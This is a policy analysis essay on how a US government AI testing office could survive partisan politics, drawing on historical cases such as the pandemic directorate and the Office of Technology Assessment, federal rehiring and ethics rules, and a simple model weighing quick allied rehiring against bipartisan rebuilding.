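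Cameron left in 2017 for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. Former Democratic senator Sam Nunn founded it with the media owner Ted Turner, although Nunn was best known for a program to secure Soviet weapons that he had set up with a Republican, Richard Lugar. Coefficient Giving helped pay for the group's index of how well prepared countries are for epidemics. A critic could therefore have made almost all the same criticisms of Cameron that were later made of AI officials.

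There is little sign that anyone did. Trump's staff kept the directorate for more than a year and put it under Timothy Ziemer, a retired admiral who had run George W. Bush's malaria program. In May 2018 the new national security adviser, John Bolton, reorganized the council's staff, and Ziemer left.

Cameron wrote in the Washington Post in March 2020 that the White House had dissolved the office and left the country less prepared for Covid. Three days later, Tim Morrison, who had led the directorate that replaced it, disputed this account in the same newspaper. He wrote that the council's staff had grown too large and that Bolton had merged three overlapping teams (arms control, weapons of mass destruction and global health) into one. He thought the combined team was stronger because the experts worked side by side.

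The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Some of the staff and duties continued, but the White House no longer had a senior official whose only job was to prepare for epidemics. Whether that counts as closing the office depends on how much the separate position mattered. It would probably be a closure under Lewis's definition, since the office's name, place in the organization and range of functions all changed.

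Neither Cameron nor Morrison suggested that the reorganization had anything to do with Cameron's new employer. The directorate became a party issue only when Covid arrived and Democrats, helped by Cameron's article, used the reorganization against Trump in the 2020 campaign. Her move to a nonprofit came before the partisan label but doesn't seem to have caused it. If anything, it freed her to argue publicly for her old office.

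Biden restored the directorate by executive order on his first day in office, and Cameron returned to lead it. In December 2022, Congress created a separate White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy by statute. Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, led the work in the Senate, and the provision became law as part of a large spending bill that 68 senators supported. AI safety advocates hope for this kind of bipartisan restoration.

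The restoration didn't last. Trump told Time magazine in April 2024 that he would probably disband the new office, which he considered a waste of money. After he returned to the White House, its director left and he didn't appoint another. Gerald Parker, who handled biosecurity on the National Security Council staff, resigned in July 2025. According to Baehler's list of staffing changes, the statutory office lost all its staff that year.

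The law still required the office to exist, but a president can comply on paper without appointing a director or hiring anyone. Members of Congress can respond by holding hearings or threatening other parts of the budget, but few Republicans were likely to do that for a pandemic office after years of bitter argument over lockdowns and vaccines. The office therefore had less support in 2025 than the 2022 votes suggested. Those votes were also for a huge spending bill, and many senators may hardly have noticed the provision for the office.

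### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress on scientific questions from the 1970s until 1995. The 1972 statute that created it included safeguards against partisanship that CAISI has never had. Six senators and six representatives governed it, with equal numbers from each party. By the end, it had a budget of about $22 million and roughly 140 permanent staff.

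Some conservatives distrusted the Office of Technology Assessment from the start. Its first director, Emilio Daddario, was a former Democratic congressman, and critics thought that Senator Edward Kennedy, an early chairman of its board, had too much influence. In the 1980s the office published skeptical reports on Ronald Reagan's plan for space-based missile defense, which confirmed many Republicans' suspicions. But its second director, Russell Peterson, had been a Republican governor, and the office kept some Republican defenders until it closed.

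John Gibbons, who had directed OTA since 1979, left in 1993 to become President Bill Clinton's science adviser, a more partisan destination than any think tank. Less than three years later, a new Republican majority stopped the office's funding. The sequence fits the stigma claim, but the complaints about Kennedy and missile defense were much older than Gibbons's move. Republicans had also promised to shrink the government and wanted to start with Congress's own staff. They argued that OTA was slow and duplicated work other bodies could do. Gibbons's new job can't have helped OTA, but there is little reason to think it was the main reason the office lost its funding.

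Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman from New York, led a failed effort to save the office. Congress never repealed the statute that created OTA, so it still exists in law, with no staff or money. Reviving it would take only an appropriation, which its supporters have repeatedly sought. In 2018 the House voted 217 to 195 against an amendment by Mark Takano, a California Democrat, to give it $2.5 million. The next year the Democratic majority in the House put $6 million for the office into a spending bill, but the Senate did not agree and the final law left the money out.

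The partisan label from the 1980s does not fully explain why the office has not been revived. Most of the support for revival has come from Democrats, but a few Republicans, including Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, backed a bill to modernize the office in 2019. Money and habit also mattered. Congress had managed without the office for more than two decades, and few voters were asking for it back.

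Meanwhile, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, took up similar work. It began a trial of technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team of about 50 people in 2019, which later grew to more than 100. GAO had a reputation for nonpartisan work, and its head serves a single 15-year term, longer than any president can serve. Members of Congress who opposed reviving OTA could support more scientists at GAO without admitting that closing OTA had been a mistake.

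The arrangement has drawbacks. Technology assessment is a small part of the work of GAO, an audit agency, and legislators no longer choose the subjects together, as they did when they governed OTA. GAO can also come under attack, as in 2025, when House Republicans proposed cutting its budget roughly in half, though the final spending law kept it level. Still, the expertise returned in a form both parties would fund, while 30 years of attempts to restore OTA itself failed.

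### Sue Gray

Sue Gray's case comes closest to the stigma claim, because her next job changed how people saw her earlier work as a career official. Gray had spent six years running the team that advises the British government on ministers' conduct, and had served under both Conservative and Labour prime ministers. In 2022 she led an official inquiry into parties in Downing Street during the Covid lockdowns. Her report damaged Boris Johnson, the Conservative prime minister, who announced his resignation that July after a separate scandal.

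In March 2023 Gray resigned from the civil service to become chief of staff to Keir Starmer, the Labour leader of the opposition. Johnson's allies immediately said the move discredited her report. Jacob Rees-Mogg, a former Conservative minister, said it made the inquiry look like a left-wing plot. Labour replied that Starmer had not discussed a job with her until long after the inquiry finished.

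Britain's Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which reviewed jobs for former ministers and senior officials, recommended that Gray wait six months after leaving government before starting the new job. It said it had seen no evidence that the offer had affected her decisions in government. The Cabinet Office then announced that she had, on the face of it, broken the civil service code by not declaring her contact with Starmer. Labour dismissed this as a political stunt. Gray started work in September 2023.

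Some of Johnson's supporters already distrusted Gray's inquiry, but she was labelled partisan mostly because of the move itself. The label also cast doubt on work she had already finished, and people who test AI models worry about the same thing happening to them. The damage to Gray's work was limited because readers who doubted her could look at evidence someone else had collected. A parliamentary committee with a Conservative majority was separately investigating whether Johnson had misled Parliament, and it had said that it would rely on evidence it collected itself and not on Gray's report. In June 2023 it concluded that he had misled Parliament, and the House of Commons accepted the finding by 354 votes to 7.

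Gray became Keir Starmer's chief of staff when Labour won the July 2024 election. She left that October after a dispute over her pay and months of hostile briefings from inside the government, and later joined the House of Lords. Her departure had more to do with rivalries in Starmer's team than with the old Conservative complaints. Her former department continued its work on ministers' conduct, and the partisan label stuck mostly to her.

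Gray's new job was also a far clearer sign of party allegiance than most. A party leader's chief of staff works openly for that party's victory, and none of the best-documented departures from Biden's AI offices led to a comparable post. A closer American equivalent would be a CAISI scientist who published a damaging report on a company close to Trump and then joined a Democratic presidential campaign. A six-month wait might make that move look a little better, but it would hardly persuade a skeptic, since Gray's didn't persuade Johnson's allies.

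### Why CAISI has survived so far

CAISI has lasted almost two years under a president who took office promising to reverse Biden's AI policy. But agencies rarely close, so its survival is limited evidence that it avoided a partisan label damaging enough to close it.

The institute opened under a Democratic president and a Republican House. In January 2025 it acquired a hostile president and a government under one party's control. The House majority stayed the same, and since Lewis measured control of Congress by the House alone, this was not a complete reversal in his terms. In the same model that produced the 236% figure, the coefficients for a hostile president and unified government are 0.41 and 0.56. Adding them and converting from the model's logarithmic scale gives

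e^(0.41 + 0.56) ≈ 2.6

so the institute's yearly risk of closure rose to about 2.6 times its earlier level. That leaves aside a general tendency for more agencies to close under Republican presidents.

If the risk had been 3% in a friendly year (an assumption, though the average in Lewis's data is about 4%), it would then rise to about 8% a year, and the office would still have roughly an 85% chance of lasting two years. CAISI's survival was therefore likely even if many Republicans dislike it. The true risk was probably higher, because CAISI is new and has no statute, and Lewis left out research institutions and offices too small for the government's official directory.

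CAISI probably benefited from being inside a neutral agency, because closing an office there saves little money and annoys people who value the agency. But the White House security staff had an equally neutral score in 2014 and still lost its pandemic directorate. CAISI also had defenders whom the pandemic office lacked in 2025, including Republican legislators who wanted its work on Chinese models. The AI industry supported it too. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and backing, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. A company's support may win Republican votes, but it also invites the progressive complaint that the center serves the firms it tests.

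The pandemic office is the more worrying comparison because it kept its legal existence but lost its purpose. CAISI is nowhere near that point, since it still has staff who test models. But it has no permanent director, and White House officials have gained more say over its work. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in institutions this powerful. A statute could require the center to exist, but it is much harder to write one that makes a president appoint such experts and listen to them.

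### The bills after the midterms

In the summer and fall of 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee each approved a bill to give the AI Safety Institute or a successor a basis in law. Both bills had sponsors from each party, but neither got through Congress before the session ended. The departures of 2025 did not cause that failure, since Biden was still president and most of the officials whose later jobs might have caused offense still worked for him.

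The bill that the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June 2026 faces the same obstacles. It doesn't appear to have become law by early December, and unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027. Supporters would then have to introduce it again and repeat the committee stage. Members often pass small bills by attaching them to the annual defense bill or a year-end spending deal, which is how the pandemic office got its statute. In the Senate, a bill on CAISI would normally start in the Commerce Committee, chaired since January 2025 by Ted Cruz, who linked AI safety groups to the Democrats before the 2024 election. The partisan label could therefore matter a good deal there, even though few voters have noticed it.

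The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms ends the Republicans' unified control of Congress and the White House. By Lewis's estimates, that alone should make the center considerably less likely to close, since its defenders will have more power over the budget. But a statute still won't be easy to pass, because neither party has close to 60 senators and Trump can veto bills until January 2029.

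A bill from a Democratic committee chair, perhaps accompanied by hearings on what the White House has done to the center, would look more partisan than one sponsored by a Republican such as Jay Obernolte. Democrats who want the center to last therefore have a reason to let Republicans lead on the bill, even though Democrats would get less public credit. They would also have to decide how hard to investigate the administration. Voters may deserve to know why the center's reports became thinner, but the bill could lose its Republican votes in a fight over that question.

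Some supporters may prefer to wait for a friendly president. A Democratic government in 2029 might give the center more money and a broader mission, and restore the word "safety" to its name. A statute signed by Trump would probably put competition with China first, and could write the duty to resist foreign regulation into law. But if Democrats win the presidency and Congress in 2028 and pass the law mostly with their own votes, the center will face Lewis's worst case as soon as Republicans win both back. A later Republican would find it harder to describe a modest law signed by Trump as Biden's project.

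The contents of the law matter as much as its timing. The pandemic statute depended on a director whom the president never appointed, so a better law for CAISI would let a career deputy run the center while the top job was vacant. It could also set deadlines for the center to publish test results, with a secret annex for dangerous details. A senator can complain about a missed deadline more easily than about a general loss of independence. None of this would force a hostile president to value the work. OTA's experience also suggests building the same testing skills elsewhere, in NIST's other laboratories or at the Energy Department, where both parties already fund scientists.

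## Rehiring the people who left

A statute can keep an AI testing office open, but the office still needs people to run the tests. A friendly president taking office in January 2029 would probably look first to the people who had done the work before. According to the reserve claim, those working at friendly organizations would return fastest.

An organization close to the party keeps a team together and free of company shares, and it also has staff who know the people who plan the presidential transition and pick the appointees. Beth Cameron returned to lead the pandemic directorate after working at a nonprofit, and Ben Buchanan entered Biden's White House from a university research center.

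Neither of those employers belonged to a party, though. Much of the advantage may come from staying out of industry, which former officials can also do by working at a politically neutral university. Federal hiring rules are a good test of this because how they apply to former officials depends on how long the officials served and where they work now.

### Political appointment

Appointment is the quickest way back and the only one in which an administration openly considers politics. The president or a department head chooses someone without a competition, and many posts don't need a Senate vote. Almost anyone can qualify, wherever they have worked. A former official with friends in the new administration has a clear advantage, because the people choosing want someone they trust.

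Political appointment suits a director or a White House adviser better than a team of testers, because an office that relied on appointees would lose its experts just as a hostile administration took over.

### Reinstatement

An agency can also reinstate a former career official without opening the job to the public. *Career and Career-Conditional Employment* (2026), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets no deadline for reinstating people who completed three years of service or who have veterans' preference. Everyone else has three years from the day they left.

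That deadline will exclude many former AI Safety Institute staff. FAI reported that virtually all the staff were still on probation in early 2025, so few can have served three years unless they had worked elsewhere in government. A tester who left in February 2025 would lose eligibility in February 2028, 11 months before the inauguration. People on fixed-term appointments don't qualify at all, because the rule covers only those who held a career post or its equivalent.

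Time in Congress extends the deadline, and so does full-time study or a job in state or local government if the hiring agency decides the experience was valuable. A job at a think tank, a private university or a company doesn't. The tester who left in February 2025 could spend two years in a state AI office and remain eligible until about February 2030, while a colleague at a Democratic think tank would miss the deadline.

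Eligible people still have to find a vacancy and persuade an agency to hire them. According to *Reinstatement*, a guide from the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM), most of those who never finished probation have to serve a new one-year period. If an agency fires them during that year, a 2026 rule gives them only a limited appeal, which OPM hears instead of an independent board.

### Direct hiring

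Agencies can hire AI specialists without the usual ranking of applicants, under a special authority that OPM issued in December 2023 to support Biden's executive order on AI. The authority covers grade 9 through grade 15, the top of the main federal pay scale. Trump revoked the order, but OPM kept the authority.

The authority ends on December 31, 2028, according to OPM's *Direct Hire Authority*, 20 days before the next inauguration. Similar authorities for scientists and cybersecurity staff end on the same day. OPM can act without a request from an agency, so a new administration could replace these authorities, but it would first have to put its own people in charge of OPM. An agency can also appoint someone after the deadline if it sent a written offer in time, which would depend on the outgoing administration.

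Direct hiring gives no preference to people from friendly organizations. A tester from an AI company can apply on the same terms as one from a think tank. The agency has to advertise the job, so it can't simply reserve a post for a former colleague. It also can't use direct hiring to fill jobs in the Senior Executive Service, the corps of top career managers.

### Loans from universities and nonprofits

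The best legal support for the reserve claim is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the staff-loan law under which Buchanan joined the White House. Its two-year loans can be extended by up to two more years. Companies can't lend staff under this law, so a nonprofit has an advantage here over OpenAI or Anthropic.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2026) requires the expert to have already worked for the lender for at least 90 days in a career position. The inauguration is only 74 days after the election on November 7, 2028, so an organization that waited for the result before hiring former officials couldn't lend them on the new president's first day. An organization that already employed a team could lend all of it.

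Universities and state governments are eligible without further proof, as are the federally funded research centers on a National Science Foundation list. Other nonprofits need a certificate from the agency that wants the expert. To get one, they have to show that one of their main functions is to provide professional advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management. A policy research group could probably meet this test more easily than a campaign group. The political leanings of a group's staff and donors don't affect its legal eligibility.

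Who pays for a borrowed expert could still make a political difference. Borrowed experts stay on the lending organization's payroll, and the agency may cover all, some or none of the cost, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *IPA Toolkit*. If the agency pays nothing, a donor is in effect paying for a government official, which is close to Ted Cruz's complaint about the Biden administration's fellows. Full repayment removes that subsidy but doesn't end the suspicion. Critics attacked Buchanan's arrangement even though taxpayers covered his salary.

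Either side can also cancel a loan at any time, so a hostile president could end every tester's loan within a week of taking office. An expert who has spent four continuous years on loan must go back to the lender for at least 12 months.

### Leave from a technology company

In 2025, the Trump administration launched another route for people in industry, the US Tech Force program, which recruits some managers who take one or two years of unpaid leave from technology companies. Many of these companies pay staff partly in shares that "vest", meaning that staff receive them in stages as long as they remain employed.

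In March 2026 the Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded that people on leave from a company could generally let shares awarded earlier keep vesting while they worked for the government. The department assumed that they would work on technical projects rather than policy and stay out of anything that affected their company. It also assumed that the company was large and publicly traded, with many kinds of customers, and did not consider executives or start-ups.

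The legal reasoning could apply outside Tech Force, but it would work poorly at CAISI. A tester on leave from OpenAI couldn't assess OpenAI's models, and might also have to avoid tests comparing them with a rival's. Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said that advising the government on AI while owning AI stock would have been "a no-go" in that White House, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026).

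The program does show that this administration accepts some AI company staff. The first partners OPM announced included OpenAI, Meta, Palantir and xAI, but not Anthropic.

### Shares and pay

Owning shares creates the biggest legal problem for former officials who now work at AI companies. A criminal statute bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. Small holdings are exempt, but the Department of Defense's *Cautionary Guidance and Disqualification* (2025), written for part-time advisers, warns that owning more than $15,000 of stock in one company creates a conflict, counting shares owned by a spouse or minor child.

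Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 shows how far some people's holdings exceed this limit. The company's roughly 5,300 employees held shares worth a combined $232 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That is an average of almost $44 million each. Early employees probably own far more than a policy specialist who joined in 2025, but even 1% of the average, about $440,000, would be 29 times the limit.

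Returning officials could sell their shares. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10% of theirs on the first day of trading. Insiders couldn't yet sell billions more, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), but such restrictions usually last months and should be over by January 2029. Unvested shares are harder to deal with because employees typically lose them when they resign.

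An official can also keep the shares and stay out of government matters that affect the company. In an agreement filed with the Office of Government Ethics, for example, one nominee with stock units in the clothing rental firm Rent the Runway promised not to work on matters that would directly affect the firm without a waiver or exemption. In most government jobs, such a promise rules out little of the work, but it would keep a CAISI director with Anthropic stock from doing much of the job.

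Pay is a simpler obstacle. The top salary on the main federal scale is just under $200,000, far below what a leading AI company can offer. Some people who have sold company shares will be rich enough not to mind the pay cut, so it may deter the companies' recent hires more than their early ones. University and nonprofit staff would usually give up less, and experts on loan to the government can keep their existing salaries.

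Senior Democrats who had taken company jobs still returned to government in 2021. According to Axios' *Top Biden aides cashed in on Wall Street after Obama service* (2021), Brian Deese had earned $2.3 million the year before at the investment firm BlackRock, and Jonathan Finer had earned almost $730,000 at the private equity firm Warburg Pincus. Deese became Biden's top economic adviser and Finer became deputy national security adviser. MuckRock's *The Obama-Biden Revolving Door* examined 77 officials who served under both presidents and found that their assets had grown by a median of 270%.

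These cases show that industry jobs don't rule out a return to government, but not which kind of employer makes a return most likely. To learn that, we would need to know how many of Obama's officials went to companies, think tanks and universities, including those who never came back.

### Ethics pledges

Presidents can impose stricter rules by making appointees sign an ethics pledge. Bill Clinton, Barack Obama, Trump in his first term and Biden all required one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ethics Pledges and Other Executive Branch Appointee Restrictions Since 1993* (2021). Trump canceled Biden's pledge on his first day back in office and did not replace it that day, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *On Day One of His Presidency, Trump Ignored Yet Another Ethics Norm*. A Democratic successor would probably bring one back.

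*Executive Order 13989* (Biden, 2021) barred appointees for two years from participating in contracts and other specific matters involving a recent employer, and limited their private meetings with that employer. A recent employer was one they had worked for in the two years before their appointment, excluding state and local governments.

Under the same terms, a director who came from a think tank would have to stay out of that think tank's grants but could still run AI policy. A director who came from Anthropic would have to leave the company's testing agreement to someone else for two years, half of a presidential term. An official who left Anthropic for a university before January 20, 2027, could take office in January 2029 without this restriction.

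Biden's rules for registered lobbyists were tougher. Anyone who had lobbied in the previous two years had to wait two years before taking a job at an agency they had lobbied or working on the same issues elsewhere in government. The rules covered lobbyists for AI safety nonprofits as well as companies. But the White House budget director could waive any part of the pledge in the public interest, and could take into account that someone had lobbied for a nonprofit or had lobbied very little.

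The pledge applied only to political appointees. A career employee who tests AI models would not have had to sign it, though the law on financial conflicts would still apply. Restrictions on an AI company's former staff therefore matter most for the few people who might run the office.

### Opposition from the left

Former officials who now work at AI companies may also meet resistance from their own side. In August 2026 the Revolving Door Project demanded that a future Democratic administration keep senior people from AI companies out of high positions, especially in AI policy and government purchasing. The group fears that companies hire former officials to gain influence over the next Democratic government as well as the current Republican one.

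This goes much further than a pledge. The group would still reject someone who sold every share and promised to avoid a former employer's affairs, because it objects to the person's ties and outlook as well as to the money. It has some reason to, since former colleagues can keep talking after a two-year restriction ends, and an official who hopes to return to a company has an incentive not to upset it.

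A ban on appointing senior staff from AI companies would do serious harm in a field with so few experienced people. It would exclude Elizabeth Kelly, the only person who has directed the AI Safety Institute under the president who created it, for working at Anthropic. It would also treat someone who worked on safety the same as someone who worked on sales. The ban could encourage future officials to choose universities over companies, but those who joined companies in 2025 did so before the group issued its demand.

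The demand focuses on senior posts, so less prominent testers might still return. It also covers think tanks and nonprofits only if the Revolving Door Project classes them as industry groups. For officials who may want to return, moving to an independent nonprofit is therefore safer than moving to a company, as the reserve claim suggests.

It is unclear whether a Democratic president would agree to the demand. Biden appointed several people who had advised large corporations, despite criticism such as the Washington Examiner's *Revolving door* (2021). But AI companies may be a more tempting target. The Revolving Door Project connects its demand with local anger over data centers, and a candidate could promise to exclude the companies' senior staff without a vote in Congress. A job that helps an official return to government under one Democrat could therefore hurt their chances under another.

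### Comparing the destinations

The ratings below are judgments that combine the hiring rules with the political disputes. They are for a former Biden-era official.

| Current employer | Ease of return | Acceptable to Democrats | Acceptable to Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic think tank | Easy by appointment; loan possible if an agency certifies the think tank | Yes | Rarely |
| EA-funded nonprofit | Easy by appointment; loan possible if an agency certifies the nonprofit | Usually, with some progressive objections | Some in Congress, but probably not the Trump White House |
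| AI company | Possible after dealing with shares; no loans under the 1970 law | Disputed for senior posts | Depends on the company |
| University | Easy, with loans of up to four years | Yes | Often |
| State government | Easy, with loans and a longer deadline for reinstatement | Yes | Depends on the state and the work |

A Democratic think tank is best for someone who wants a political appointment from a Democrat and is willing to give up the chance of serving in Republican administrations. For a technical specialist, it has no clear legal advantage over a university, which can lend staff to the government without special certification and carries less political risk.

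An EA-funded nonprofit is a less certain choice. Republican senators have accepted EA-funded fellows, but the Pentagon has attacked effective altruism by name. An official who goes to such a nonprofit avoids holding company shares but still faces questions about its donors.

State government has advantages that are easy to overlook. It is the only one of the five where paid work normally extends the deadline for reinstatement, and Biden's pledge did not restrict dealings with a former state employer. How a state job looks politically depends on the job. David Sacks would probably have distrusted someone who enforced California's AI law, but a similar job in Texas or Utah might reassure Republicans.

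But the employers that are easiest to return from don't always keep people's technical skills current. An AI company gives its staff access to unreleased models and enough computing power to study them, which most universities and state agencies can't match. After four years at a university, a former tester might be easy to rehire but out of practice. One who spent those years at Anthropic might be excellent at the work but unable to test Anthropic's models. A government that needs both kinds of tester would have reason to hire from several places.

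### Speed and survival over two terms

A friendly president might rehire allies quickly or spend longer building support in both parties. A simple example shows when each choice gives the office more years of work. The numbers are assumptions, not estimates from past cases.

Suppose the office is already closed when a friendly president begins a four-year term. Another four-year term follows, and *t* is the probability that the second president is hostile. If allies run the office, it reopens after six months but has a 30% chance of surviving a hostile president. A bipartisan rebuild takes two years and has an 80% chance of surviving one. The office always survives under a friendly successor, and if it closes again, it does so at the start of the second term.

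Allied rehiring gives 3.5 years of work in the first term. Adding the expected years in the second gives

3.5 + 4[(1 − t) + 0.3t] = 7.5 − 2.8t

The bipartisan rebuild gives two years in the first term, so its total is

2 + 4[(1 − t) + 0.8t] = 6 − 0.8t

The totals are equal when 1.5 = 2t, or t = 0.75, so allied rehiring gives more years than the bipartisan rebuild only if the chance of a hostile successor is below 75%. At 50%, for example, allied rehiring gives 6.1 years and the bipartisan rebuild gives 5.6.

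The break-even point is high because moving fast guarantees a gain of 1.5 years. The bipartisan route raises the chance of survival by 50 percentage points, which is worth two years on average, but only if a hostile president takes office.

History suggests that the chance is usually below 75%. Between 1952 and 2020, a party won the White House from its rival ten times, and it lost the next election in three of those cases (1980, 2020 and 2024), or 30%. Two of those losses were in the last two elections, so 30% may be too low for current politics. But a president from the other party won't necessarily be hostile to the office.

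Small changes to the assumptions can matter more than the election odds:

| Change to the example | Chance of a hostile successor at which the routes are equal |
|---|---|
| No change | 75% |
| Bipartisan rebuild takes one year, not two | 25% |
| Allied office has a 10% chance of survival, not 30% | 54% |
| Allied office has a 50% chance of survival | None; allied rehiring always leads |
| The next president serves eight years, not four | 38% |
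| Bipartisan talks fail 10% of the time and leave no office | None; allied rehiring always leads |

The comparison depends especially on the chance that an office run by allies survives. If that chance is above 42.5%, allied rehiring gives more years than the bipartisan route even when a hostile successor is certain. An office under a hostile president faces a risk of about 8% a year, as worked out earlier, which gives it a 72% chance of lasting four years. Halving that risk, as a statute might, raises the chance to about 85%. With those figures, the bipartisan route would gain at most half a year in the second term after losing 1.5 years in the first.

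But in those figures, an office counts as surviving if it still exists on paper. The White House pandemic office was established by statute and still lost its staff. If only years of useful work count, 30% may be more accurate for an office full of one party's allies, but 80% may be too optimistic for the bipartisan version.

Restarting in six months would also take some luck. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, according to OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, so an agency could hire a first group of testers in six months, but it might not also find a director, complete security checks and sign new agreements with companies. Staff loans would help if the experts already worked for an eligible lender.

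The example also counts every year equally. If AI develops quickly, a test in 2029 might prevent more harm than one in 2035. If each of the 1.5 extra early years is worth a third more than a later year, the break-even point rises to 100%. Supporters who expect dangerous models soon therefore have a strong reason to prefer speed, even if it makes the office more partisan.

### Combining the two routes

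A president can sometimes combine the two routes. If allies can reopen the office in six months while Congress works on a bipartisan law, and the law still gives the office an 80% chance of survival, the expected total is 7.5 − 0.8t. That is higher than the total from either route alone, unless a friendly successor is certain, in which case it equals the total from allied rehiring.

Early hiring might reduce Republican support for the law and make the office less secure. Hiring early and passing the law would still be better than waiting for a bipartisan rebuild, as long as the office's chance of survival stayed above 42.5%. But a dispute over the first people hired could stop the law from passing.

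Combining the routes should be easiest if CAISI is still open in 2029, because a new president could add staff without announcing a relaunch. CAISI could borrow testers from universities or hire them directly, and they could come from several employers. Republican sponsors might be more willing to accept former Biden officials in technical posts if the sponsors helped choose the director.

Borrowed experts would then need permanent posts to stay beyond their loans. An agency can use direct hiring to fill these posts if it advertises them. Someone who started a one-year probation by January 20, 2032, would finish it before the next president took office in January 2033.

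A permanent post would offer less protection if the job counted as policymaking. Under Schedule Policy/Career, agencies can quickly remove people in policymaking jobs for reasons that include "subversion of presidential directives", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *OPM finalizes regulation enabling firing federal employees for political reasons* (2026). Unions have challenged the rule in court. Even if a friendly president repealed it, a later one could bring it back, so testers would be safer in jobs that clearly involve measurement rather than policy.

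The routes are most likely to conflict over the choice of director. A former official from a Democratic think tank could start work at once, but Republican senators might see a vote for CAISI as a vote for that person. If the president insists on an ally and those senators insist on someone neutral, the office probably can't have both an experienced director immediately and a better chance of a lasting law.
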